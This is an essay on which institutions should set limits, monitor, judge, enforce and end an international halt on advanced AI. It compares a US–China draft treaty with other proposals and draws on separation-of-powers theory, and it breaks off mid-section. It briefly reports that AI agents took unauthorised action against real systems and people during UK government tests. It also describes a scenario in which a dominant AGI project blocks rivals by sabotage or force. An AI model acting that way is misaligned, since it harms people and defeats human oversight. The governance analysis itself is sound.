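# One authority or several: who should hold the power to enforce a halt on advanced AI development

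## What powers does a halt on advanced AI require?

A halt on advanced AI is an enforced prohibition on developing AI beyond a set limit until agreed conditions for lifting it are met. Nobody has imposed one, but many people have called for one or for the means to impose it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically all mental work). According to the text in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 senior staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI signed a statement asking for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI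 race* (2026) reported that by September executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow down on their own, and wanted restraint across the whole field.

Most of this debate concerns how to halt AI development, with much less attention to who would maintain the halt, possibly for decades. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The need for a recipient, meaning an institution that takes over the power to maintain a halt, could arise in two different ways.

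A coalition of states could enforce a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. So the leading states need to be able to enforce a halt beyond their own borders. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* of its work on AI governance describes an "off switch", a capacity to monitor and restrict frontier AI that governments could build before they agree to use it. They might then agree to use it after a disaster.

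The other way is through a single actor whose own AI has made it dominant. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people in every domain, uses it to build much stronger AI and becomes able to block every rival by sabotage, persuasion or force. The project alone then decides whether to give power back. Forethought labels the scenario speculative, and it depends on very fast and very concentrated progress. Another essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes with approval Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else's AGI. The essay proposes spreading the work over many actors, because a lab that plans to do it alone will alarm other labs and armed forces.

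The position of an institution that receives enforcement powers depends a good deal on whether they come from a coalition or a dominant AI project. Coalition members keep their armies and budgets, and can cut off funding to an institution they come to dislike. A dominant AI project can hand over legal authority but keep the AI, which leaves the project with the actual power.

### The five powers

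"Maintaining the halt" covers at least five separate jobs.

A halt requires someone with the power to set limits on training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a chip performs) and require approval for runs above 10^22. Whoever holds this power would probably have to lower the 10^24 limit more than once, because a fixed limit permits more capable models as algorithms improve, unless the halt also slows research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today, about twice what they estimate went into DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model. The same power covers granting exemptions, for instance for medical technology.

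Monitoring means gathering and checking evidence on whether the rules of the halt are being kept. The standard example is counting chips, which is feasible because the supply chain is so narrow. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML builds. The draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an NVIDIA data-centre chip) to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their peak speed, would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors can ignore anything smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts from the premise that without such checks neither side could know that the other had stopped.

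Adjudication is deciding, on the evidence, whether a violation has occurred. Suppose the rules cap each training run at 10^24 FLOP and say nothing more. A company trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then trains the same model further with another 4 × 10^23. The inspectors and the company may agree on every figure in the logs and still disagree about whether this was two legal runs or one illegal run, so somebody has to rule. Rulings can also depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence.

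Enforcement means imposing consequences, from sanctions such as visa bans to physically stopping a project, for example by seizing the chips in its data centre. A body given this power can have full legal authority to enforce a halt but no practical means of doing so. Some proposals would have states hold keys to each other's AI hardware, so that any of them could shut a project down by withholding its key. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that nobody has such keys, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

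The last power is the power to decide when the halt ends. Its holder would, for example, certify that the conditions are met and raise the computing cap. Finke finds that this power has received little attention and that older treaties offer little help. None of the agreements Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, names criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how an unhappy member may leave. Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it and the signatories decide whether to accept them.

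The people judged against those conditions would have a strong incentive to game them. Finke expects companies to try to meet the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose, and points out that someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage AI incidents to prolong it.

The power to end the halt also overlaps with the power to set its limits. Finke notes that raising a computing cap far enough amounts to ending the agreement. A body that can change the cap freely could therefore end the halt through a series of technical updates without announcing it. The obvious precaution is to let one body tighten the limits quickly but require much wider consent to loosen them.

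### Three kinds of division

People who say that power over AI should be "divided" can mean quite different things.

Having several authorities may mean splitting functions among bodies, so that one agency counts chips, a tribunal rules on disputes and a third institution imposes sanctions. This is divided authority. Under a single authority, one body monitors, adjudicates and enforces. Separation-of-powers theory, the constitutional tradition of keeping lawmakers, judges and executives apart, is about dividing functions in this way.

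Having several authorities can also mean giving them all the same function. For example, two inspectorates could count the same chips and compare totals, so that if one is careless or bribed, the other may notice. Such arrangements are common in polycentric governance, where several decision centres are formally independent but take account of one another.

Dividing the power to enforce a halt may also mean splitting votes inside one body. A council of twelve states that needs nine votes to order an inspection is still one council. Forethought's proposals for an AGI coalition take this approach. Member countries would hold voting shares that are weighted by country and then fixed, so that a state able to create digital citizens could not multiply its votes.

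Mixing these up leads to bad predictions. A single authority run by two states, each with a veto, may be much harder to move than three agencies with clear mandates. Three agencies whose heads all answer to the same government are only formally separate. Some arrangements also look like one kind and work like another. A rule that inspectors from two rival states must both sign before a training run can start looks like a second check, but it also lets each state block the other's research.

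### Capture, deadlock and accountability

Capture is control of an institution's decisions by an interest the institution exists to restrain, or by one member using it against others. AI companies would be the most likely source of the first form. The second is more specific to international bodies, where a state might demand inspections of a rival's data centres to learn its industrial secrets. An inspectorate that hires all its experts from the companies it inspects, and expects them to return there, may come to share the companies' views even if no one takes a bribe or breaks a rule.

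A deadlock occurs when no decision is reached, either because veto players (actors whose agreement is required) disagree or because a required body cannot meet. The default rule then determines what happens. Finke's five-year halt lapses unless the signatories reach an agreement, while under a treaty of unlimited duration the same disagreement keeps the halt in place. A veto player who benefits from the default can therefore secure it by refusing to agree.

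Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. An inspectorate that publishes a thorough annual report is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody can dismiss its director, overturn its findings or cut its budget. It also matters whom an agency answers to. It may answer to the two states that fund it but not to the country whose laboratory it closed by mistake.

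### Two errors

Whoever holds the power to enforce a halt, whether one body or several, can fail to stop a real violation or can use the power wrongly, either by honest mistake, such as closing a hospital's computing centre on bad intelligence, or through deliberate abuse. Better evidence makes both errors less likely. For a given quality of evidence, a design that reduces one error generally increases the other, because a lower bar for acting catches more violators and more innocent parties.

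A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the two harms. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected violation is real, *M* the harm from missing a real one and *W* the harm from acting wrongly. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If acting against an innocent target and missing a violation are equally harmful, the recipient should act once a violation is more likely than not. If missing a violation is ten times worse, it should act once the probability of a violation reaches 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. But ten out of eleven targets it acts against at exactly that probability will be innocent.

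Scher and colleagues put *M* very high because they regard the creation of even one superintelligence outside the treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who accepts that will want to give the power to a body that will act on thin evidence. But *W* can be enormous too, since bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start a thermonuclear war. People who disagree about who should hold the power often do so because they disagree about the sizes of *M* and *W*.

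Whichever side is right, the formula favours inspecting on slight suspicion and requiring much stronger grounds before using force. *W* depends on what the recipient does, and a needless inspection does far less harm than a needless air strike. Wrongful enforcement also does harm more slowly. Finke argues that members who feel they have lost too much sovereignty become more likely to break the agreement, so careless enforcement may produce some of the violations it was supposed to prevent.

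### The undeclared cluster

The following hypothetical case illustrates how these powers would be used. A halt is in force, with limits like those in the draft treaty. The intelligence service of one member, the reporting state, tells the other members that a second member, the host state, is operating an undeclared cluster equivalent to about 2,000 H100s, worth about $60 million at 2025 prices. The evidence is satellite heat imagery and some shipping records, and the service does not want to reveal how it got the records. The host state admits that the building exists but says that a public institute uses the chips for medical research, which the halt permits.

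Both states could be telling the truth. The draft treaty allows research on drug discovery and medical diagnosis, but it requires every cluster of this size to be in a monitored facility. The host state may have broken the rule on declaring chips without doing anything dangerous with them. Or it may be lying, and 2,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in just under twelve days.

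Somebody now has to decide:

1. whether the report is credible enough to pursue, and how much of its evidence the reporting state must show;
2. whether inspectors go in, who chooses them, and what they may look at in a building that holds patients' data;
3. whether the chips must stop running in the meantime, which would be enforcement before any finding of guilt;
4. how far the medical exemption stretches, since a model of protein shapes is an easy case and a general language model that reads medical journals is not;
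5. whether the host state has committed a violation, and whether it was a late declaration or a forbidden training run;
6. what the consequence should be, from a formal reprimand to removing the chips, sanctions or force;
7. who reviews the affair afterwards, and who compensates the institute if the suspicion was false;
8. whether the limits need to change, or whether the halt can continue at all if members no longer trust each other's declarations.

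Under the timetable that Scher and colleagues propose, an accused state has five days to explain itself and must then admit inspectors within 24 hours of an approved request. If the other members wait for the explanation, six days can pass before anyone sees the chips, even if the members spend no time deliberating. That is half the time the cluster needs.

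## Who would hold these powers under current proposals?

The most detailed published proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would create two institutions. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve inspections of suspicious sites. A Coalition Technical Body would administer the halt by tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and keeping the technical rules up to date. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would get a seat on the Council only if its existing members agreed.

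Three months before the draft appeared, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) described one international body that would both monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The draft's Technical Body is weaker because, although it does a lot of monitoring, most of the enforcement stays with governments.

### The Council and the Technical Body

The Council can act only if both its members agree, whereas the Technical Body's decisions stand unless a Council member vetoes them. A proposal to change the whitelist of permitted training techniques, for example, would therefore be more likely to pass if it came from the Technical Body, because neither state would have to approve it. The exception is urgent changes to the computing limits, which the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, can make alone but which lapse after thirty days unless the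 Council approves them.

The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her at any time. Recall is a Council decision, so neither the United States nor China could remove a Director-General alone, but either could refuse a second term. A Director-General who wanted a second term would have good reason not to upset either government late in the first. The two states also pay for the Technical Body, because its regular budget comes from Council members.

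The United States and China would also do much of the monitoring themselves. Each would run its own verification programme on top of its existing intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to pass everything it receives to both, unfiltered. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, anywhere in the coalition, would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A Brazilian company planning a mid-sized weather model would need both signatures, and either inspector could demand changes.

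Ordinary members have a smaller role. They can share intelligence, complain about each other and request inspections. Each sends a representative to the division that decides which research to ban, and each must have a domestic agency that punishes people who do banned research. They attend a review conference every three years, but they can only recommend amendments to the treaty. The Council adopts amendments by agreement among its own members. Only the Council can end the halt, because the treaty has no expiry date and no one else can rewrite it.

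The United States and China would hold power at every stage, although the draft formally assigns monitoring to the Technical Body, adjudication to the Council and enforcement to the member states. The two countries make up the Council, and they choose, fund and can overrule the Technical Body. They are also the members best able to enforce decisions. The draft has neither an independent court nor a Technical Body with its own income, either of which would truly divide power.

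Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no halt would work without both countries, and that neither would trust anyone else's inspectors to catch the other cheating. They also argue that the treaty can adapt faster if few governments have to approve each change. These are good arguments for giving the two states a great deal of power over the treaty, but weaker ones for letting each state vote on its own case.

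### The undeclared cluster, by the clock

Take the undeclared cluster of 2,000 H100s again, and suppose that neither the reporting state nor the host state sits on the Council.

Under Article XI of the draft, the reporting state notifies the host state of its complaint and sends a copy to the Council and the Director-General. The host state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and has five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the reporting state can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council approves the request, inspectors must be admitted within 24 hours of the approval.

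The table compares these deadlines with how much computation the cluster could do. The calculation is based on chips running at half their peak speed and training starting when the complaint is made. The second assumption is generous, since training may have started months earlier.

| Time since complaint | Step in the procedure | Computation so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | None | 10^22, above which a training run needs approval |
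| 28 hours | None | 10^23, the limit for further training of a finished model |
| 36 hours | Deadline for acknowledging the complaint | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 5 days | Deadline for explaining | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| 6 days | Inspectors enter, if the Council approved at once | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 12 days | None | 10^24, the limit for any training run |

The 28-hour row is probably the most worrying. Anyone trying to cheat quickly would probably train a strong existing model further rather than train a new one from scratch. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models companies had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released many such models for public download. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit for this kind of training, but the cluster would pass that limit eight hours before the host state had to acknowledge the letter.

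Article X allows any member with credible information to request an inspection without waiting five days for an explanation. Inspectors would then arrive, at best, about a day after the complaint. That depends on how quickly the Council acts, and the draft sets deadlines for everyone except the Council. Two governments that must each consult their intelligence services, their lawyers and probably their heads of government could easily take longer than the five days the host state has to explain itself.

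The reporting state must also decide how much evidence to show. Anything it gives the Council goes by definition to the United States and China, as does anything it gives the Technical Body. An intelligence service that wants to protect the source of its shipping records may prefer to say nothing, especially if it is friendly with one of the two powers and spies on the other.

After the Council approves an inspection, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That should stop anyone from removing the chips, which would fill about 250 standard servers, but it would not stop an operator from deleting training logs. The host state and the reporting state must both approve the inspectors. The Technical Body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors ready, which helps, but there is no time limit for agreeing on names if a government objects to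 those proposed.

The host state could possibly be made to switch off the chips in the meantime. Article VII requires owners to power down AI hardware whenever the Technical Body finds that it cannot verify how they are using it. Nobody can verify the use of an undeclared cluster, so the Director-General could order a shutdown on the first day without accusing anyone of forbidden training. A lawyer for the host state would reply that this article is about declared facilities. It would be worth settling the point in the text, because a temporary shutdown would set an honest medical institute back by only a few days while denying a dishonest one the computing time it needs.

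The Council then decides whether the host state broke the treaty. The failure to declare the chips is easy to establish, but the Council needs the inspectors' findings to determine whether somebody also trained a forbidden model. The Council can order more monitoring, require the host state to give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Article XII allows members to take Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes, without the Council's permission. A member must have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also publish a statement of what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an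 action that meets these conditions, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

The evidence in this case probably falls short. The draft's presumption of bad intent applies to unauthorised AI development beyond the limits, and satellite heat images do not show whether a cluster has exceeded them. The reporting state would also need some evidence of what the chips were doing, but it decides for itself whether it has enough, and the only formal check on that judgement comes after it has attacked the building. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but concede that no treaty can stop a country from acting when it believes its security is at stake.

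The right to take Protective Actions is mostly theoretical for a small country. If the reporting state has no long-range aircraft and few hackers, it must persuade someone else to act, most likely one of the two states that just considered its complaint.

### The same cluster in China

Now put the cluster in China, and let the United States be the reporting state. Everything said here applies equally with the roles reversed.

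China still has to acknowledge the complaint and explain itself. But a challenge inspection needs the consent of every Council member, and the draft has no rule barring a member from voting on its own case, so China can block the inspection. It can also prevent the Council from finding a violation and veto a shutdown order from the Technical Body.

Some monitoring would continue. Inspectors could keep working at declared Chinese data centres, because the treaty itself requires China to admit them there. The United States would still monitor by satellite, and Chinese engineers could still report violations through protected channels. So the veto is most useful to a government that wants to hide a cluster outside the declared system, which is the kind of cluster challenge inspections are meant to find.

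The United States could impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has another veto. Beyond that, it could take a Protective Action against China, a nuclear-armed state. The Council would review the attack, and the United States could block any finding against itself. Despite its elaborate procedure, the draft would therefore leave the two countries that matter most to enforce the halt on each other through espionage and threats, which they can already use.

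A stronger rule would change what a refusal means, even though inspectors still could not enter a Chinese military base without China's consent. If China had a duty to admit inspectors, turning them away would be an open violation, and Japan or Germany could impose sanctions without having to assess American intelligence reports. Under the draft, China can legally use its seat to vote against the inspection, and other governments learn very little from that vote.

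The veto can also protect other countries. A state close to either power could host an undeclared cluster and hope its patron would vote against an inspection. The patron might even have put the chips there.

### Who sets the limit, and who may exceed it

Other proposals are less detailed, and most were not written as plans for a long halt, but they differ widely in who would hold these powers.

Proposals disagree about where to set the limit and how often to revise it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, found that the thresholds for regulating a training run varied from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. One proposal would have the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computing thresholds, prefer a revision every couple of months. If the computation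 needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a limit that is right when it is set will be three times too high a year later. With a revision every two months, it would be only about 20 per cent too high by the next one.

A hundred governments cannot easily meet every two months, so a standing agency seems better suited to revising thresholds often. Scholefield and colleagues find the same choice in domestic law, where the EU's AI Act, a repealed American executive order and a vetoed Californian bill all left threshold revisions to an executive agency.

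Several proposals also exempt someone from the limit. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose a global cap on training computation and a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international laboratory that could train models above the cap. MAGIC would also maintain a kill switch to stop AI development in an emergency. The United States similarly proposed putting dangerous atomic energy work under one international owner in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

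Scientists at an organisation like MAGIC would be the only people in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI, and the organisation could stop anyone else who tried. Even if they were honest, they might come to see their own project as safe and everyone else's as reckless. Someone outside MAGIC would have to monitor it, preferably someone not hoping to work there.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to solving this. It too proposes a joint international laboratory for systems whose risks are very high but tolerable, and a ban on anything more dangerous until adequate safety measures exist. But it suggests a separate agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a council for the main political decisions, a commission for scientific advice and an adjudication mechanism for disputes. This is the clearest division of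 functions among the proposals compared here, though the list of institutions does not include an enforcement body.

### Who judges, and who has to prove what

Scholefield and colleagues would have technical experts judge the risks. Their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, sets a computing threshold above which auditors examine a developer's models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Because the network would monitor, adjudicate and at least begin enforcement, it is close to a single authority made up of national bodies.

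Such a network needs a rule for disagreements, for instance when the American institute finds a model acceptable and the Japanese one does not. It also needs the right members, and China is not among the seven governments that Scholefield and colleagues list as having safety institutes or similar bodies as of early 2025.

More basically, tests of AI models are not yet good enough to rely on this heavily. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, because nobody can anticipate every way it might cause harm. A worrying result also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since a model that answers hard questions about biology may still be of little use to an amateur who wants to make a weapon.

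With evidence like this, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that their systems are safe, so work would stop if a test was inconclusive. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose view Scholefield and colleagues also discuss, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can intervene, which would let work continue after the same result. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a bioweapon. Such a trial could persuade a sceptical minister, but it takes time, and a network that waited for such trials would pause very little.

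### Who enforces

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and three colleagues, would begin with national regulators and add new international institutions in a later phase. In the first phase, which aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, each country would have a regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making". It could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

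A national regulator can send the police, which an international body cannot do. But the plan assumes an independence that China's regulators do not have, since they work inside ministries that the Communist Party leads. American regulators have a different problem if the president wants the country's AI companies to win. A regulator in either country could be useless against a project its government wanted, even if it was very effective against a company that had defied the government.

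Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described in 2025, leaves enforcement to the great powers themselves, with no central institution. Each power watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any that might give a rival a decisive advantage. The threats begin with cyberattacks and may extend to missile strikes on data centres. In a more orderly version, states would keep their data centres deliberately vulnerable and might install off-switches that they control jointly. This arrangement avoids the risk of a central institution becoming corrupt or deadlocked. But each state decides for itself when to act, and it acts to prevent a rival's dominance. If two rivals advanced towards superintelligence at the same speed, they might never have reason to carry out their threats.

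A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" would divide these powers between an international organisation and its member states. The organisation would hold most of the world's frontier chips in a small number of secure facilities and could cut off anyone who misused them. Member states would keep their own means of intervening, from shared off-switches to unilateral action in extreme cases. The states' powers would guard against a tyrannical organisation, and the organisation would reduce the need for states to spy on and sabotage each other. The obvious drawback is that many more parties could force a shutdown, including governments that would like to slow a competitor.

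The table sets out who would hold each power. A dash means that the summary of the proposal names nobody.

| Proposal | Sets limits | Monitors | Adjudicates | Enforces | Ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China draft treaty | Technical Body, unless a Council member vetoes | Technical Body; US and China separately | Executive Council | Member states; Council can order or recommend measures | Executive Council |
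| *A Narrow Path*, first phase | National law | National regulators | National regulators | National regulators | Planned term of 20 years |
| MAGIC with a computing cap | Member states, at yearly meetings | — | — | MAGIC, with a kill switch | — |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Treaty text | Network of safety institutes | Network of safety institutes | Network, by ordering a pause | — |
| Framework Convention | Council and agency | Agency | Separate mechanism | — | Council, by implication |
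| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Agreement among members | International organisation and each state | — | International organisation and each state | — |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Each state for itself | Each state for itself | Each state for itself | Each state for itself | No formal halt to end |

The last column has the most gaps. Some are understandable, since a plan for supervised development doesn't need a rule for ending a halt. But anyone who adapted MAGIC or the Conditional Treaty for a long halt would have to add one, and each obvious candidate for making that decision has a drawback. MAGIC would be deciding whether to give up its own monopoly. The safety institutes could report on whether a model is dangerous, but they can't test whether the public is ready for superintelligence.

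Of the proposals in the table, only the Framework Convention has a separate body for settling disputes. The others either give that job to a body that also monitors or enforces, or don't assign it to anyone.

### Newer designs avoid a world authority

Three more recent contributions would leave more power with national governments, or at least postpone the question of who commands whom.

ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and security, bases its model on bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for banks so large that their failure would endanger the global system, and each country kept its own bank supervisors. Frontier AI developers could be regulated the same way. This seems politically much easier than a world inspectorate, and it covers the right companies. But a bank supervisor generally wants its banks to survive,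 which gives it a reason to apply the standards. Shared standards would be of limited use with a government that has decided to race for superintelligence, because it does not want its AI companies to stop.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions to govern continued development. Domestic regulators would supervise companies, and an international agency would evaluate models and accredit the regulators. A separate agreement would give countries access to advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. The fourth institution is an AI project led by the United States with its allies, which leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of the project's five phases. Scher and colleagues put agreement with the adversary first. Their order is better for a halt, because an allied project without China gives Beijing a reason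 to speed up, whatever the allies say about safety.

China proposed its own candidate, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025. A commentary on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities under a treaty. The agency's statute took years to negotiate, and its members' differing interests often produce deadlock. The commentary recommends starting with a general framework convention and adding specific obligations later in protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues favour the same sequence. States would sign such a convention sooner, mostly because it would leave out the clauses that let somebody enforce a halt.

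### What evaluators can do in 2026

All these designs would draw on bodies that governments have already begun to build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, regulate general-purpose AI. None of them hosts a frontier AI developer. The survey reviews their laws, guidance and strategies provision by provision and records missing rules as carefully as existing ones.

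Almost every evaluation body in the sample can test a model and report that it is dangerous, but lacks the power to act on its findings. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey places a binding duty of evaluation on the companies that build the models.

This is a serious problem for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which needs institutes that can order a pause. It also matters for the US–China draft, under which every member would have an agency that can punish banned research. Most of these governments would have to pass new laws before they could comply with either treaty. The survey leaves out the United States and China because the frontier developers are there.

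Existing prohibitions are also the wrong type for a halt. Schwab and colleagues found that they address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Under rules on use, a regulator has to wait until somebody misuses the model. A halt forbids making the model at all, even if its developer would have used it only to design vaccines.

Reporting rules also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's AI Act with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, which found that neither requires companies to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count. Both omissions would help someone evade a halt by splitting a forbidden project into pieces that each looked harmless.

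Evaluators find problems that warrant action. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. It recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month.

It is unclear whether governments will give evaluators more power. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people deploy AI. He also thinks that the EU's enforcement against frontier companies is politically fragile, and that no international instrument can bind an American government that regards AI development as a strategic necessity. Researchers at Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, expect meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and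 only where institutions already exist to build on.

If Chatham House is right, the powers governments give their evaluators before such a crisis matter a good deal. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. A parliament could, for example, authorise its safety institute to enter a data centre and suspend a training run. The country would then have experienced inspectors and a court that had heard the first appeals, and a treaty could use both. A government that waits for the treaty would have to hire and train its inspectors while the halt was in force.

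## Why separate monitoring, judging and enforcing?

Most current proposals let the institution that monitors a halt, or the one that enforces it, also judge violations. English judges objected to such arrangements long before anyone had a theory of separated powers. In 1606 the London College of Physicians fined Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and later jailed him. The College policed the trade, heard the case, ordered the punishment and kept half the fines. In 1610 the chief justice, Edward Coke, ruled for Bonham, partly because the College could not be a judge in a case in which it was also a party.

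The rule that nobody may judge their own case applies even to honest judges. The College's officers may have sincerely believed Bonham was a quack, but he was also their competitor, so they stood to gain from convicting him. The US–China draft treaty breaks the rule whenever the suspicious data centre is American or Chinese.

### Montesquieu and the separate judge

Montesquieu built a general theory of government around this problem in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Vile (1998) traces much of the theory to John Locke and to English writers of Montesquieu's time.

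Montesquieu distinguishes the power to make laws, the power to carry them out and defend the state, and the power to judge crimes and disputes. He defines political liberty as the peace of mind people have when they believe they are safe, and says it requires a government under which nobody need fear anyone else. This definition suits a halt quite well, because a state deciding whether to open its data centres cares about what inspectors could do to it, even if they have behaved perfectly so far.

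A judge who also makes the law can change it to fit the defendant. In the earlier example, a company trained one model in two stages, each below the computing cap. A body that both wrote the cap and ruled on the case could find out whose company it was before deciding whether the training counted as one run or two. A judge who also enforces the law has the force to act on his own suspicions, and Montesquieu thought he might behave "with all the violence of an oppressor".

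Montesquieu used the Italian republics as his example of one body holding all three powers of government. They had state inquisitors and a "lion's mouth", a box where informers could drop written accusations at any hour. A halt would need a similar channel so that an engineer who knows about a secret cluster can report it safely, but the people who receive the reports should not also decide who is guilty.

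Montesquieu called most European monarchies moderate because their kings, though they both made the laws and carried them out, left judging to their subjects. This implies that if the designers of a halt could separate only one function, it should be judging.

Montesquieu did not want the other powers to obstruct enforcement. He thought a legislature should examine how officials had carried out its laws but should not be able to stop them midway, as the Roman tribunes could. That is a good rule for a temporary shutdown, which a tribunal can lift a week later, but a bad one for an air strike, which can't be undone.

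### Madison's doubts about written limits

Critics of the US Constitution charged that it mixed powers Montesquieu had said to separate. James Madison, one of its principal drafters, answered in *Federalist* 47, a 1788 newspaper essay, that Montesquieu objected only to one department holding the whole power of another. Some overlap, such as a president's veto over new laws, was permissible, and Madison went on to argue that it was necessary.

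Madison's reason, in *Federalist* 48, was that written boundaries had already failed. Several American states had declared in their constitutions that the departments must stay separate, but their legislatures had taken over the work of the others anyway. Madison called such declarations "parchment barriers". Pennsylvania had created a Council of Censors to check whether the government was obeying the constitution. The Censors met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had repeatedly violated the constitution, for example by deciding cases that belonged to the courts. According to *Federalist* 50, their findings did not change what the legislature did. Most of today's AI safety institutes are in much the same position, because they can report problems but cannot force anyone to fix them.

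In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison offers an alternative to relying on written limits on power. Each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not control their pay. Each also needs the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them. Madison wanted to create that motive by tying officials' ambitions to the powers of their office, so that they would defend those powers to get ahead.

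The head of the Technical Body in the US–China draft would fail all these tests, because the two governments on the Council control the appointment, its renewal and the budget, and either can veto the agency's decisions. A single long term and a budget set by formula would help more than a treaty sentence declaring the Technical Body independent, which would change very little. Madison relaxed the rule on appointments for judges, because people with permanent posts soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

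Madison also accepted that the departments could not all be equally strong. He expected the legislature to dominate in a republic, so he recommended dividing it into two chambers and strengthening the weaker executive. In a halt, the enforcer would usually be the strongest party, especially if it controlled the AI that made the halt possible. Madison's reasoning suggests splitting enforcement itself, perhaps by giving one institution the off-switches for AI chips and another the power to impose sanctions. Adding a committee to watch a single all-powerful enforcer would repeat Pennsylvania's mistake.

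### Who proposes, who agrees and whom voters can punish

Separating powers can also make abuse worse. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, used a model to work out when separation helps. In the model, politicians want to divert public money to themselves, and voters can punish them only by dismissing them.

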